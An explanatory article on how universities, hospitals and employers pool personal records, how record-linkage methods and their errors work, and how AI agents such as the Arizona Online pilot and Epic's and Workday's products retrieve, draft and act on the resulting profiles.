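# Pooled institutional records and AI agents that act on people

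## What institutions hold about people, and what an AI agent adds

Universities, hospitals and employers keep personal records in many separate computer systems, each usually bought or built by one department for one job, such as student registration, payroll or laboratory testing. Since the 1990s, institutions have increasingly connected these systems so that staff can query them together. Data connected in this way are *pooled records*, whether copied into one store or linked where they are. More recently, institutions have begun to connect AI agents to pooled records. An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps with software tools. It can look a person up across several systems and then act on what it finds, such as by writing to a student or changing an entry in a personnel file.

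### The records

Ines is an invented second-year student at a large public university in the United States. The University of Michigan's *ViziBLUE*, a public inventory of the personal data that the university collects, has 20 categories and gives a fair idea of what her university would hold about her. The enrolment system, called M-Pathways at Michigan, has her registration and grades. The university's *Student Record Data* page also lists academic discipline and probation, and passport details for students who study abroad. Canvas, the learning platform, holds her essays, quiz answers and chat messages, and *Academic Data* also lists records of when a student opened a reading and for how long. Whenever her phone joins a Wi-Fi access point, the network logs her username, the building, floor and room, and the time. Michigan keeps those logs for 90 days, according to *WiFi Location Data*.

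*Protect your M Card* explains that a student can use one card to open doors, pay for meals, borrow books and board buses. According to *Michigan Dining Data*, the dining office can see whether her student account is on hold. The housing office has records of disability accommodations, religious observance, contract violations and any criminal background, as listed in *Student Housing Data*. The financial aid office has records of her family's income and her loans, the health centre has her chart, and the conduct office has any complaint against her.

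Harold, who is also invented, is a patient in London, and the records about him are narrower and more intimate. London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *General privacy notice*, last updated in September 2025, covers treatments, medicines, allergies, test results and scans, along with religion, sexual orientation, genetic data and criminal convictions. It also covers complaints, recordings of phone calls, footage from body-worn cameras, and details of his car that a contractor collects in the car park, which Harold might not think of as hospital records. In a typical hospital, the chart, the laboratory, the imaging archive and the pharmacy run on different software, even where the chart displays results from the others.

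Michigan's *Employee Record Data* is unusually specific about what the university records about its staff. If Colin works in the maintenance department, personnel software holds his salary history and any grievances and disciplinary actions. A time clock records when he arrives and which clock he used, and a training system lists his courses. Benefits enrolment records include whether he smokes and his children's Social Security numbers, and payroll records include any court-ordered deduction from his wages. According to *Recruiting & Hiring Data*, the university also has interview notes and background checks from before his first day, as well as drug test results and fingerprints if it obtained them. Other employers monitor their workers more closely. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed public comments from 2023 on the digital monitoring of workers, which most often mentioned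 cameras and microphones, computer monitoring software, geolocation, tracking applications and devices worn on the body.

Few people ask to see everything an institution holds about them, but Eric Natividad, a student at Mt. San Antonio College in California, did. The Markup's *He Wanted Privacy. His College Gave Him None* (2023) followed him around a campus of more than 26,000 students and drew on contracts that reporters obtained through public records requests. Canvas logged the pages he opened and the time he spent on each. Cameras on three enforcement vehicles and at 11 fixed points in the garages read number plates. The tutoring centre required a card swipe, and the college told him it used the swipes to count visitors for state grant applications. Analytics services recorded visits to a college web page about coping with anxiety. When he registered in 2022, he asked whether he could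 opt out and was told he could not.

One of Natividad's professors mentioned being able to see in Canvas whether students logged on together from the same place. Natividad and his friends began to stagger their log-ons so they wouldn't look like they were cheating. Their fear had some basis. In 2021, Dartmouth professors used Canvas logs to accuse 17 medical students of opening course materials during an online exam. The students argued that the logs were wrong, and the university dropped the charges. At Mt. San Antonio, The Markup documented data collection by many offices and vendors, but reported no case in which the college had combined the data and acted on the result.

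### How and why institutions join them

For each fact, an institution usually treats one system's entry as authoritative. That system is called the *system of record*. It is the student information system for a grade, the chart for an allergy, and the personnel file for a job title. The University of Michigan has an office whose job is to keep the employee record accurate "from hire to retire".

Pooling adds a new system alongside the systems of record, which keep running. A *data warehouse* is a separate store of data that staff extract from working systems and organise for reporting. Arizona State University built one in the 1990s for student, financial and personnel data, according to EDUCAUSE, the association for information technology in higher education. A *data lake* also holds copies, but in raw or lightly processed form, so it can include documents and logs as well as tables. *Developing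 a Data Lake* (Anderson and Key, 2024) describes one at Lehigh University that serves student success programmes, prediction and routine reporting. A *linked overlay* leaves the data in place and fetches them on request. Northern Arizona University's *Data Engineering and Custom Solutions* describes "shortcuts" that link live to data where they are already stored, partly to save storage and energy. The same platform also supplies data to the university's AI agents.

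The differences matter when an entry is wrong. If the registrar corrects Ines's grade, an overlay shows the new grade at once, a warehouse shows the old one until its next refresh, and a forgotten extract in a lake may show the old one for years. The designs differ little in who can learn what about her. In each, one query retrieves records that used to take several, provided the software can tell that a card number, a login and a patient number belong to the same person.

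The reasons for pooling records are mostly mundane and good. The University of the Pacific, with nearly 7,000 students, counted 265 separate software applications on its campuses. Staff there compiled the main endowment report for donors by hand from five departmental reports, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Laying the Foundation*, a case study sponsored by the warehouse vendor. Syracuse University's *Building a Campus Data Backbone on Microsoft Fabric*, also promotional, reports that running Wi-Fi and sensor data through a common platform raised the accuracy of the university's room-occupancy estimates from about 80% to 95%. Syracuse says it keeps those signals anonymous, and estimating occupancy doesn't require names. But the University of Michigan gives "earlier and more effective interventions" as one aim of its pooled learning data, and intervening requires knowing who the student is.

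Conflicting definitions are another reason, and pooling alone does not settle them. *When AI Meets Data*, an EDUCAUSE Review article by two data managers at Rowan University in New Jersey, describes what happened when they connected a language model to campus data. "Freshmen" meant students with few credits in some offices and first-time entrants in others. When asked to show enrolment, the model added up every academic year and reported 600,000 students. When asked for average aid per student, it combined loans and work-study with grants. Rowan then built vetted datasets with agreed definitions and kept the model away from the raw tables. Errors in totals are easy to spot and mostly embarrassing, but the same confusion about one person is harder to notice. For example, a student whose aid the university has awarded but not yet paid out looks funded under one definition and short of money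 under another.

AI has become an argument for pooling records. Campus Technology's *Before AI, Fix Your Data* (2026) warns that an application with access to only part of an institution's knowledge will give partial and "sometimes dangerous" answers. The warning is fair, since software with access to Harold's prescriptions but not his allergies is worse than software with access to both.

### Protection by accident

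Keeping records separate also protected people, though hardly anyone designed it to. In 2018, at least 25 departments and offices at the University at Buffalo collected student data, much of it from card swipes, according to *Data Trackers*, an investigation by the student newspaper, The Spectrum. A few senior administrators could access all of it, but no single department could see a student's whole card history. When athletics wanted to match students' addresses to its own card data, it had to make a "business case" and got only building names, not full addresses. Campus police could watch residence-hall door swipes directly but had to ask the dining service for its records.

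An officer who wanted to know where a student ate on Tuesday therefore had to find the right office and ask someone who could refuse. The deputy police chief told The Spectrum that nobody had ever refused in an emergency, but that immediate access to everything would help when a student went missing at 2 a.m. on a weekend. That is a strong argument for access in such a case. But officers had to go through the same steps for every request, including idle and malicious ones, and some of those were presumably never sent as a result.

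The arrangement also worked against students, who could hardly object to uses of their data that they had no practical way of discovering. The newspaper filed a freedom of information request for all card data on one of its own editors, and eight weeks later it had received records only from the dining service.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court used the term *practical obscurity* for the protection that scattered files give and that compiling them would destroy. A journalist had asked the FBI for a businessman's "rap sheet", a compiled history of arrests, charges and convictions, and the FBI refused on privacy grounds. An appeals court sided with the journalist, reasoning that the entries were already public at the local agencies they came from. The Supreme Court reversed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that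 a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information" (quoted in Davis, *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, 2001). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) advised federal agencies to apply the idea to any personal information with only limited public availability.

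The ruling concerns what federal agencies must release to outsiders, and does not limit a university that combines its own files. Davis argues that it turns public records into private ones merely because a computer has made them easy to find, and that lower courts have used it to shield government from scrutiny. It is also odd that a news organisation could lawfully build the same database by sending reporters to every courthouse. These objections are strong where the records show how a government behaves. They do less to weaken the ruling's underlying observation that assembling scattered facts about a person produces something new, even when none of the facts is secret.

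### From reading to acting

When institutions pool their records, nobody has to go from office to office to collect them. Until recently, searching the pooled records still took a person who knew which tables to query and had a reason to spend an afternoon on it. An AI agent can now do much of that work.

A language model alone produces only text. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it a goal and tools, such as a database query or an email function, and running it in a loop. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a request that includes the details the tool needs. Ordinary software ideally checks the call, then carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks its next step. Rowan's first prototype used a cautious version of one such step. The model saw descriptions of the tables but never the data, and it wrote a database query. A separate application checked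 the query and ran it through a read-only account.

That account had *read access*. *Write access* is permission to change a record or trigger an operation, including sending an email, even if no database entry changes. Read access has its own risks. The Rowan managers point out in EDUCAUSE Review that one badly written query can pull tens of thousands of records. A mistake made with write access directly affects someone. The managers worried that software might take a loosely worded sentence as an instruction to drop a student from a course or update a grade. The AI Advisor they are building prepares such steps, then waits for a person to confirm them.

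Dropping a student is a *consequential action*, meaning one that changes a person's standing, money, care, job or education, or starts a process that can. Referring Ines to the conduct office also counts, because it starts a process that may end her enrolment two months later, even though her enrolment doesn't change that day.

Software acted on personal records long before language models. Early in the Covid pandemic, administrators at the University of Maryland considered using card data to find students who had stopped visiting the dining halls and might need a wellness check. The Markup reported that students surveyed about the idea did not mind it, but thought the university should wait five days before sending anyone.

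Suppose Ines has not swiped in for five days. With a *dashboard*, an adviser sees the gap and decides what to do, perhaps remembering that Ines mentioned a trip home. Michigan State University's *Student Success Dashboard Privacy Statement* describes a real dashboard, which records students' appointments with advisers. With a *fixed rule*, the system alerts the residence hall after five days without a swipe, whatever the reason. Such rules are common. At Mt. San Antonio, the system alerted an officer to a number plate without a valid permit, and at Buffalo, registering for certain classes let a student's card open the relevant doors. A rule can be crude, but the people responsible for it can read it beforehand, and it does the same thing every time.

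An agent starts from a goal, such as checking on students who may be in difficulty. It might query the swipes, go on to Canvas and the Wi-Fi logs, notice a hold on Ines's account, and then choose between emailing her, booking an appointment and alerting the counselling service. Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance, and it could be different for another student. This flexibility is useful because the agent may find that Ines's phone has been on the library Wi-Fi all week and leave her alone, where the rule would have sent somebody to her door. But the agent can also use any data within its reach that seems relevant, not only the data a rule's author named, so a wider pool lets more of Ines's life affect what happens to her.

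*Purpose limitation* is the legal rule that an organisation which collects personal data for stated purposes may not use them for incompatible ones. European and British law has tests for what counts as compatible. *Function creep* is the spread of a system or dataset from its original use to others that nobody told the people concerned to expect. Workplace monitoring is prone to it. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, published in September 2025, reports that seven of the 11 organisations interviewed warned that employers could use monitoring tools for unintended purposes. Trade association representatives said that most of the tools exist for safety and security and may measure productivity badly. For example, a wristband that warns a worker when his heart rate climbs too high is a poor way to judge whether he works hard enough. But once its readings are in the same pool as his personnel file,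 a manager can use them for that purpose without asking anyone.

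## How separate records are joined into one profile

Software assembles Ines's profile from many systems at her university, though it appears as a single description to anyone who looks her up in the pooled records. The steps begin with copying data and end with a dashboard or a language model that takes questions in ordinary English. A mistake at any step can reach the finished profile, where it usually looks like a correct entry.

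### Extraction and cleaning

The first step is extraction, in which a scheduled job copies chosen tables out of the student information system, Canvas and the card system, or a connector fetches them on request. Whoever sets this up chooses the columns and may not know how staff actually use them. At Rowan University, one department typed course prerequisites into a free-text comments field even though the database had a separate column for them. According to EDUCAUSE Review, the university's language model checked that column and found it empty. If a disability office recorded Ines's extra exam time in the same way, her profile would show no accommodation.

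Cleaning then makes entries comparable by removing duplicates, putting dates in one format and making spellings consistent. In *Linking migration and hospital data in England*, Burns, Wyke and colleagues set out to link the pre-arrival health checks of 1.8 million migrants and refugees to hospital records. They stripped accents from names and allowed for hyphens and apostrophes that one system recorded and another left out. They then searched the NHS patient register in five rounds, each with different matching rules. Some rounds allowed for extra forenames, and the last swapped the day and month of birth.

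Of the people found, 78% turned up in the first round, but about a quarter of the refugees turned up only in the third, compared with less than 3% of people on other kinds of visa. A project that stopped after two rounds would have looked successful overall but missed about a quarter of the refugees it could have found.

### Matching entries to people

*Record linkage* means deciding which entries in different systems belong to the same person. The simplest method is exact matching on an identifier. If every system stores Ines's student number, the software joins the entries that share it.

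Exact matching fails when the identifying number is missing or mistyped. For *Health and Socioeconomic Factors in School Readiness and Achievement* (2026), researchers wanted to link the neonatal records of 23,862 very premature babies to school records. NHS England could not identify 6,617 of the babies (27.7%) because their NHS numbers were missing or incomplete.

Without a shared number, software has to compare details such as names, birth dates and addresses. People sometimes change or misspell these details, and different people can have the same ones. Suppose the tutoring centre keeps its own booking list without student numbers. One entry has Ines's surname and birth date but a different postcode. The entry could be Ines's from before she moved, or another student's.

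Fellegi and Sunter worked out how to weigh such evidence while at Canada's national statistics office. Their method, set out in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), is still among the most widely used. It needs two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both entries belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the entries belong to different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software Splink, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence.

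When a field agrees, the odds that the entries belong together are multiplied by m/u. When it disagrees, they are multiplied by (1−m)/(1−u), which is normally less than 1. Taking the base-2 logarithm turns each multiplier into a *weight*, so that the software can add weights up instead of multiplying. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds. With illustrative numbers, the tutoring entry compares with Ines's student record like this:

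| Field | Result | m | u | Multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | agrees | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 1,900 | +10.9 |
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | +7.6 |
| Postcode | disagrees | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.202 | −2.3 |

The university has 40,000 students and exactly one of them made the booking, so before any comparison the odds that it was Ines were 1 to 39,999. Together, the three results multiply those odds by about 73,000, giving odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 65% chance that the entry is hers.

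The result is less surprising when expressed as numbers of people. Among the 39,999 other students, the expected number who share both her surname and her birth date by chance is 0.1. If the entry is hers, there is only an 18% chance that the surname and birth date would match and the postcode would have changed. The probabilities that the entry is hers and that it belongs to another student are therefore fairly close.

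A fourth field can resolve most of the uncertainty. Suppose the tutoring centre's entry also includes a first name, with an *m* of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.01. If the first names agree, the odds that the entry belongs to Ines rise to about 164 to 1, or 99.4%. If they disagree, the chance falls to about 16%.

This arithmetic assumes that the fields are independent, both when two entries belong to the same person and when they belong to different people. An error in the name must not make an error in the address more likely in the first case, and a chance agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely in the second. Suppose the fourth field were age in years instead of first name, with an *m* of 0.98 and a *u* of 0.05. The formula would raise the chance to 97%, even though age adds no information, because two people with the same birth date always have the same age.

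Twins break the assumption too, because they share a birth date and usually a surname and an address. In *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017) checked links between the hospital records of mothers and babies. Twins and other multiple births made up about 20% of the babies linked to the wrong mother, but under 3% of those linked correctly.

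Fellegi and Sunter point out that agreement on a rare surname should count for more than agreement on a common one. Software that uses one average *u* for every surname therefore gives too much weight to matches on common names. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) notes that the original method also judges each pair of entries separately, so it can link one booking to several students. Checking whether any other student fits equally well would change the 65%. Later methods can account for these competing matches and for fields that depend on each other.

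The institution then has to choose two thresholds. In Fellegi and Sunter's scheme, the software links pairs above the upper threshold and rejects pairs below the lower one. A person checks the pairs in between. Manual checking is expensive, so the rule keeps this group as small as the chosen error rates allow. The tutoring entry belongs in this group. An institution can avoid the expense by setting both thresholds at the same value, but then the software has to treat a 65% chance as either a match or a non-match.

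Some software also displays scores that are easy to mistake for probabilities. Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, the documentation for a patient-matching product, says the product's search score leaves out the starting odds. By its formula, the tutoring entry would score about 99.999%. The documentation warns users to treat the score as a ranking, but a clerk or an AI agent that sees only the number could mistake it for near certainty.

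### How often matching goes wrong

The best tests compare the links that software makes with a more reliable record of people's identities. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, tested the exact-matching rules that the NHS in England then used to connect a patient's hospital visits. They ran the rules on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care whose patients a separate audit had already identified using more information and manual checks.

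The rules made 176 false matches, or 0.2% of the admissions that should have stayed separate, and missed 3,609 true matches, or 4.1%. In about a third of the missed matches, the sex and birth date agreed but the NHS number and postcode were both different or missing. A child whose family had moved and whose number was missing from one admission could therefore be recorded as two patients.

A more recent test involved two hospital groups in Los Angeles, UCLA Health and Cedars-Sinai. Both use Epic, patient-record software that searches nearby hospitals for a patient's records the evening before an appointment. In *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026) compared Epic's record links for 849,157 patients with those of a commercial product that uses machine learning, and reviewed a sample of 1,200 patients by hand.

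An estimated 99.6% of Epic's links were right, but Epic found only 61.5% of the patients that either system could match. At its middle setting, the other product found 92.2%, and 99.4% of its links were right. It had the advantage of using scrambled Social Security numbers, which the hospitals had kept out of Epic's matching to protect privacy.

Epic's caution makes sense because a wrong merge is hard to undo. Even so, an error rate of 0.4% would link about 640 patients to someone else's record, although the sample was too small to estimate this number precisely. The false matches in the study included twins and people with similar common names who shared a birth date.

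Matching errors often affect some groups more than others. In the intensive care study, the odds of at least one missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for White children. The odds of a false match were about four times as high, but that estimate is based on only 82 children with false matches. *Data Linkage*, an older review by Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues (2010), found 14 studies that compared ethnic groups. Seven reported lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference.

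The quality of the source data explains part of the pattern. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Fellegi-Sunter method on four pairings of Indiana health datasets, using 62,000 hand-reviewed pairs of records. A combined accuracy score, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across racial groups. But the clearest differences were between datasets. Matching was less accurate in newborn screening records than in the state's main health exchange for White, Black and Asian patients alike. The two reviewers disagreed on 3.9% of the pairs despite having the full reference data, so some pairs are hard for anyone to judge.

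A lower linkage rate can have causes other than error. In *Linking education and hospital data in England*, Libuy, Harron and colleagues (2021) linked 95% of 2.29 million pupils to a hospital record. Pupils from ethnic minorities were less likely to be linked, and 11.8% of those matched to the NHS register needed one of the looser matching rules, compared with 4.2% of White pupils. But some of the unlinked pupils may never have been to hospital.

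In a later and much larger linkage of 25.3 million people, *Linking population-level education and hospital data in England* (Nguyen, Ramzan and colleagues, 2026) reported linkage rates of 89% for Black people and 95% for White people. The paper attributes the differences mainly to patients who had opted out of sharing their data, which would mean that links are often missing because patients' choices were respected.

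Researchers can adjust their statistics for a 4% miss rate, but that adjustment doesn't help an individual patient. If the software misses a match, Harold's profile may lack an allergy that another hospital recorded. If it merges him with someone else, his profile will include a stranger's history. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (2026) describes a case in which staff let a patient die after a cardiac arrest because they followed a "do not resuscitate" order from another patient's record, which someone had opened by mistake. After a wrong merge, such an order would appear in the patient's own chart, so staff could follow it even if they opened the right record.

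No matching method can catch an error made before matching began. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (2026), a survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent reported a surgical consent form uploaded to the wrong patient's file. Matching would have correctly joined that file to the patient's other records, with the wrong form still in it.

### Definitions, scores and old copies

After the software links the entries, it still has to combine fields that offices define differently, as Rowan's offices did with "freshmen". For example, the library might call a student "active" until her card expires, while the registrar calls her "active" only while she is registered. A profile with a single "active" field has to use one meaning, and an adviser who reads it may assume the other.

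Records often conflict even on basic facts. *Completeness, agreement, and representativeness of ethnicity recording* (2023) compared the ethnicity that family doctors and hospitals in England had recorded for 13 million patients. The records matched for 93.3% of patients overall, but for only about a third or fewer of those recorded as "mixed" or "other".

Forms cause some of these conflicts. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (2024) studied three American health systems for children. Two offered only "Hispanic" and "non-Hispanic" as ethnicities, while the third offered ten options. When the researchers asked parents, they found that one system had recorded the wrong race for up to one child in five. A rule such as "use the latest entry" makes the profile consistent but doesn't establish which entry is right.

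Software then calculates *derived fields* from other fields. A common one in universities is a score for a student's risk of dropping out. Some systems that calculate this score consider whether a student stops going to the cafeteria for lunch, or whether she visits the library or gym, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2019).

A derived field repeats earlier errors in a form that is harder to recognise. If the tutoring booking belonged to another student, Ines's count of tutoring visits is wrong, and so is any score that uses it. An adviser who sees only "risk: 72" has no way to notice the error. Removing the booking later doesn't change the score until the software recalculates it.

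Copies also go out of date between refreshes. In EdTech Magazine's *Why Higher Ed IT Teams Are the Key* (2026), Vanderbilt University's chief data officer says that nightly updates are enough for most uses because university data do not change quickly. That is reasonable for enrolment reports, but if the bursar lifts a hold on Ines's account at 10 a.m., an agent working from the previous night's copy could still email her that afternoon to say she cannot register.

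Some copies are much older than a day. In the English schools project, the final merge left out 21,524 pupils, or 0.9%. The researchers used a fixed extract of hospital data, while the NHS kept updating the original and its patient identifiers. A hospital's own records can also miss events elsewhere. *Optimizing the Retrieval of the Vital Status of Cancer Patients* (2022) describes how French researchers matched hospital patients to the national death registry to find their dates of death. Without such a link, a hospital could keep writing to a patient who has died.

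The last step is the *query layer*, which lets people or agents ask questions without knowing how the tables work. A language model turns each question into a database query, as in Rowan's prototype. An institution can put a *semantic layer* between the model and the data. This is a set of approved definitions that specifies which field "enrolment" refers to, which term to count and which tables to join. Rowan built one after early errors. For example, when a staff member asked for all undergraduate courses, the model used a field that contained the value "UG" but was not the one the university used to identify them.

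According to EDUCAUSE Review, Rowan's system still tends to make an assumption when a question is ambiguous, whereas a person would ask what the user meant. A semantic layer can reduce such mistakes, but it can't correct errors in the tables. If another student's tutoring visits are in Ines's record, even a perfectly written query will return them as hers.

### Sensitive facts in ordinary data

Ordinary records can also reveal things a person never told the institution. The reasoning is the same as in matching. Suppose, again for illustration, that 3% of students fast during Ramadan, and that 80% of them stop using their cards for lunch that month, compared with 2% of other students. If Ines's lunch swipes stop, the odds that she is fasting are multiplied by 40, and the chance rises from 3% to about 55%.

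Door swipes at the building that contains the prayer room are a second sign. If fasting students are ten times as likely as others to have these swipes, and the two signs are independent, the chance that she is fasting rises to about 93%. Neither the dining office nor the office that manages the doors holds a record of her religion, but anyone who can query both offices' records can make a good guess. The guess could be wrong, since a student who is ill or short of money may also stop buying lunch.

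Joining records can also reveal a sensitive fact without any guessing. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (2026) linked the records of 5.86 million American patients, 93.9% of those in the study, to Census Bureau data. The researchers could then see the race and ethnicity of patients whose medical records lacked this information, and found that Asian and Pacific Islander patients were especially likely to be missing it. Where both sources had an entry, they disagreed for 8.0% of patients, so filling the blanks from the census would also have introduced some conflicting information.

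The study measured what linkage exposes, not how accurately anyone could infer religion or illness from meals and door swipes. But linkage and inference both get around the common safeguard of restricting access to the sensitive column. Hiding a field called "religion" leaves the lunch swipes visible, and an agent that infers Ines's religion from them may write it into a case note as an ordinary comment, with no label showing where it came from.

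## How an agent turns a profile into an action

A wrong or revealing profile has little effect on Ines until somebody acts on it. At the University of Arizona, software now prepares that action for the staff who support online students. The university has described the process in enough detail to follow it from the first query to the last entry.

### The Arizona pilot

Each student success coach at Arizona Online, which runs the university's online degrees, is responsible for about 1,200 students. *Using AI to Expand Proactive Student Success Outreach* (2026), a case study from UPCEA, an association for online and continuing education, reports that coaches often had to gather information by hand from separate systems. In early 2025, the university began testing software from Risely AI, a startup founded that year.

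The University of Arizona's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI* describes three connected systems. Brightspace is the learning platform, the student information system holds enrolment data, and Trellis records the university's dealings with each student. The agent can read all three but write only to Trellis, so it cannot change a grade or lift a hold.

The software flags a student to the coach when a trigger applies, such as a falling grade average, a negative early progress report or an enrolment hold. The coach opens a briefing page that combines the student's history from all three systems, and the software uses it to draft an email. The coach edits the draft and sends it through Outlook, and the software records the contact in Trellis. If Ines studied there, a coach who had never met her could write to her about a hold and a week of missed log-ins without looking them up in three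 programs.

The university describes the flag as only "a score crossing a threshold". It calls the software agentic because of the drafting, routing and logging that follow. Those steps seem to run in much the same order each time, so this part of the pilot is closer to a fixed procedure with variable wording than to an agent that decides how to work through the records. Coaches can also ask open questions, such as which students have not replied this month, and the agent finds the answer by searching across the systems.

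The entry in Trellis matters because the next briefing will draw on it. If the email was about a hold that the bursar had already lifted, Trellis will still show that a coach contacted Ines about a hold. The software can also transcribe meetings and turn them into notes and action items, so a remark she makes about her health could end up in her record.

The university reports a 32-fold increase in "outreach productivity". UPCEA gives the underlying counts as nearly 5,000 emails in the seven-week pilot, compared with about 400 in a year beforehand. That is about 12 times as many emails in total, or about 93 times as many per week, and neither matches the reported 32-fold increase. The increase is very large on either basis, but it measures emails sent, not whether more students stayed enrolled. The university also says that more students replied but gives no figure.

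The more important result is whether students stayed. The University of Arizona says that fall 2026 retention and re-enrolment figures will show more, but it does not appear to have published them by early December. They may be hard to interpret, since neither account of the pilot mentions a comparison group. The university is extending the software to academic advising and working on projects for the registrar, the financial aid office and the bursar. Those offices control enrolment, aid and holds, so write access would matter much more in their systems than it does in a contact log.

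Georgia State University has better evidence, from an earlier and simpler system. It has used conversational AI to support students since 2016, according to Fife's *AI Success Coaching at Georgia State University* (2024), a post for the company Mainstay. Many students who accept a college place never arrive, because they miss some task over the summer. *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College* (2017) describes a field experiment in which researchers assigned some incoming students to receive text messages about the particular tasks they needed help with. These students were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time.

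Earlier programmes had achieved similar gains, but with far more work for staff. The experiment is good evidence that software can help people by using their records to contact them. The problem was unusually well suited to this approach, though, because the students wanted to enrol and the messages told them what to do next. A reminder is not enough for a student who is failing chemistry or running out of money.

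### From retrieving to deciding

An agent with access to pooled records can do six kinds of things. The table lists them in rough order of consequence, using Ines as the example.

| Action | Example | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Collect her grades, holds and log-ins | A member of staff sees a false picture, or facts they had no reason to see |
| Rank | Place her 51st on a coach's list | She waits, or hears from nobody |
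| Draft | Write an email about her hold | The coach can correct it before she sees it |
| Contact | Send the email | She has read it, and only a second message can correct it |
| Change a record | Put a hold on her account | Other offices and systems act on the hold until someone notices |
| Decide | Dismiss her from her course | She must appeal, and may lose a term even if she wins |

The biggest practical step is from drafting a message to contacting someone, because until then a mistake can stay inside the office. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, argues that research on agent safety must distinguish proposing a message from sending one. In Arizona, a proposed message goes through the coach before it is sent.

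The table's order is only approximate. Logging an email in Trellis changes a record, but usually matters less to Ines than the email itself. An action can also start others further down. For example, a draft drug order in a hospital becomes a real one when a doctor signs it, and a pharmacist may then prepare the drug.

### What hospitals use and what Epic plans

Epic, the patient-record company whose matching software the Los Angeles study tested, has 43.7% of the market for acute-care hospital records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). It sells its AI features as Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing and operations.

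Art mostly retrieves information and drafts text. More than 300 healthcare organisations use its summaries of patients' records. In a survey by Epic, 68% of users said that summaries drawing on notes from other organisations had shown them something they would otherwise have missed. Art can also listen to an appointment, draft the clinician's note and queue orders. The clinician then reviews its work.

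The most striking benefit in Epic (2026) is at The Christ Hospital, where Art picks out unexpected findings in radiology results and prompts follow-up. The hospital detects 69% of lung cancers early, compared with 46% nationally. This comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to Art, since the hospital's patients and screening may also differ. But failing to follow up on a nodule is a serious and familiar error, and preventing it is one of the best reasons to let software read charts.

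Penny works on *prior authorisation*, the approval an American insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment, and on appeals when an insurer refuses. At Summit Health, a medical group, Penny cut the time to submit medication requests by 42%, and staff accepted 92% of its responses without edits. That acceptance rate could mean the drafts were good or that busy reviewers had stopped reading them closely. Organisations also write appeal letters 23% faster with Penny.

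For now, Penny prepares this work for staff to approve. But Epic says that Penny will eventually "complete coding sessions and appeal submissions independently", within limits that each organisation sets. Coding here means translating a patient's care into the standard codes used to bill insurers. Epic gave no date in its March announcement. Penny would then contact insurers and change records itself instead of only preparing drafts, so a wrong diagnosis code could reach an insurer before any employee had read it.

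Emmie already changes records without an employee's involvement. Patients at Ochsner Health had used it to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments by March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). That saved almost 750 hours of staff time, or about three minutes per appointment. Rescheduling is probably the least worrying use of write access in any of these products, because the patient asks for the change and will usually notice a wrong date.

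Agent Factory, Epic's fourth product in this area, lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code. Early adopters are using it, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. Most of these agents write summaries, although HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) calls them autonomous. At Advocate Health, one summarises a patient's history for the pharmacist who verifies medication orders. Others automate parts of infusion scheduling and send patients messages to prepare them for treatment. HLTH does not report whether staff approve those messages first.

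At ECU Health in North Carolina, an agent summarises records for nurses who arrange transfers between hospitals, which saves about 20 hours of chart review a week. ECU says the agent has not invented any facts since it went into use. But the nurses save time by not reading the whole chart, so they have fewer chances to catch an invented fact.

### What employers use and what Workday plans

Workday, which sells personnel and payroll software, lists a larger range of agents. Sana Coach supports performance reviews and feedback. A payroll agent looks for mistakes before payday. A scheduling agent recommends changes to shifts and handles swaps, "looping in managers as needed". The phrase does not specify how often a manager sees a change before it takes effect. Analysts can also use AI to investigate personnel data and submit changes, which go through the employer's usual approval chain.

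Employees can make some Workday requests from a chat window, including in Microsoft's Copilot. ERP Today's *Workday Is Testing How Much Enterprise AI Should Be Allowed to Do* explains that Workday still completes the task under the employer's existing permissions and approvals. If Colin asks for a week off this way, his manager still has to approve it.

Workday expects to offer a Personnel Action Request Agent to US government customers in 2027. Personnel actions include hiring, promotions, reassignments, pay changes and separations, which end someone's employment. Workday says that routine actions now take 22 to 45 days and that the agent could cut processing time by up to 60%.

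An employee waiting for a promotion to reach her pay would benefit from faster processing. But payroll, benefits and audit records all draw on the same entry, so an error would spread just as quickly. ERP Today argues that agencies will need to know what the agent changed, which policy it applied and who approved the change. The agent could mainly speed up paperwork or begin to make decisions about people's jobs, depending on how much it does before a person approves its work.

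### How a ranking can settle the outcome

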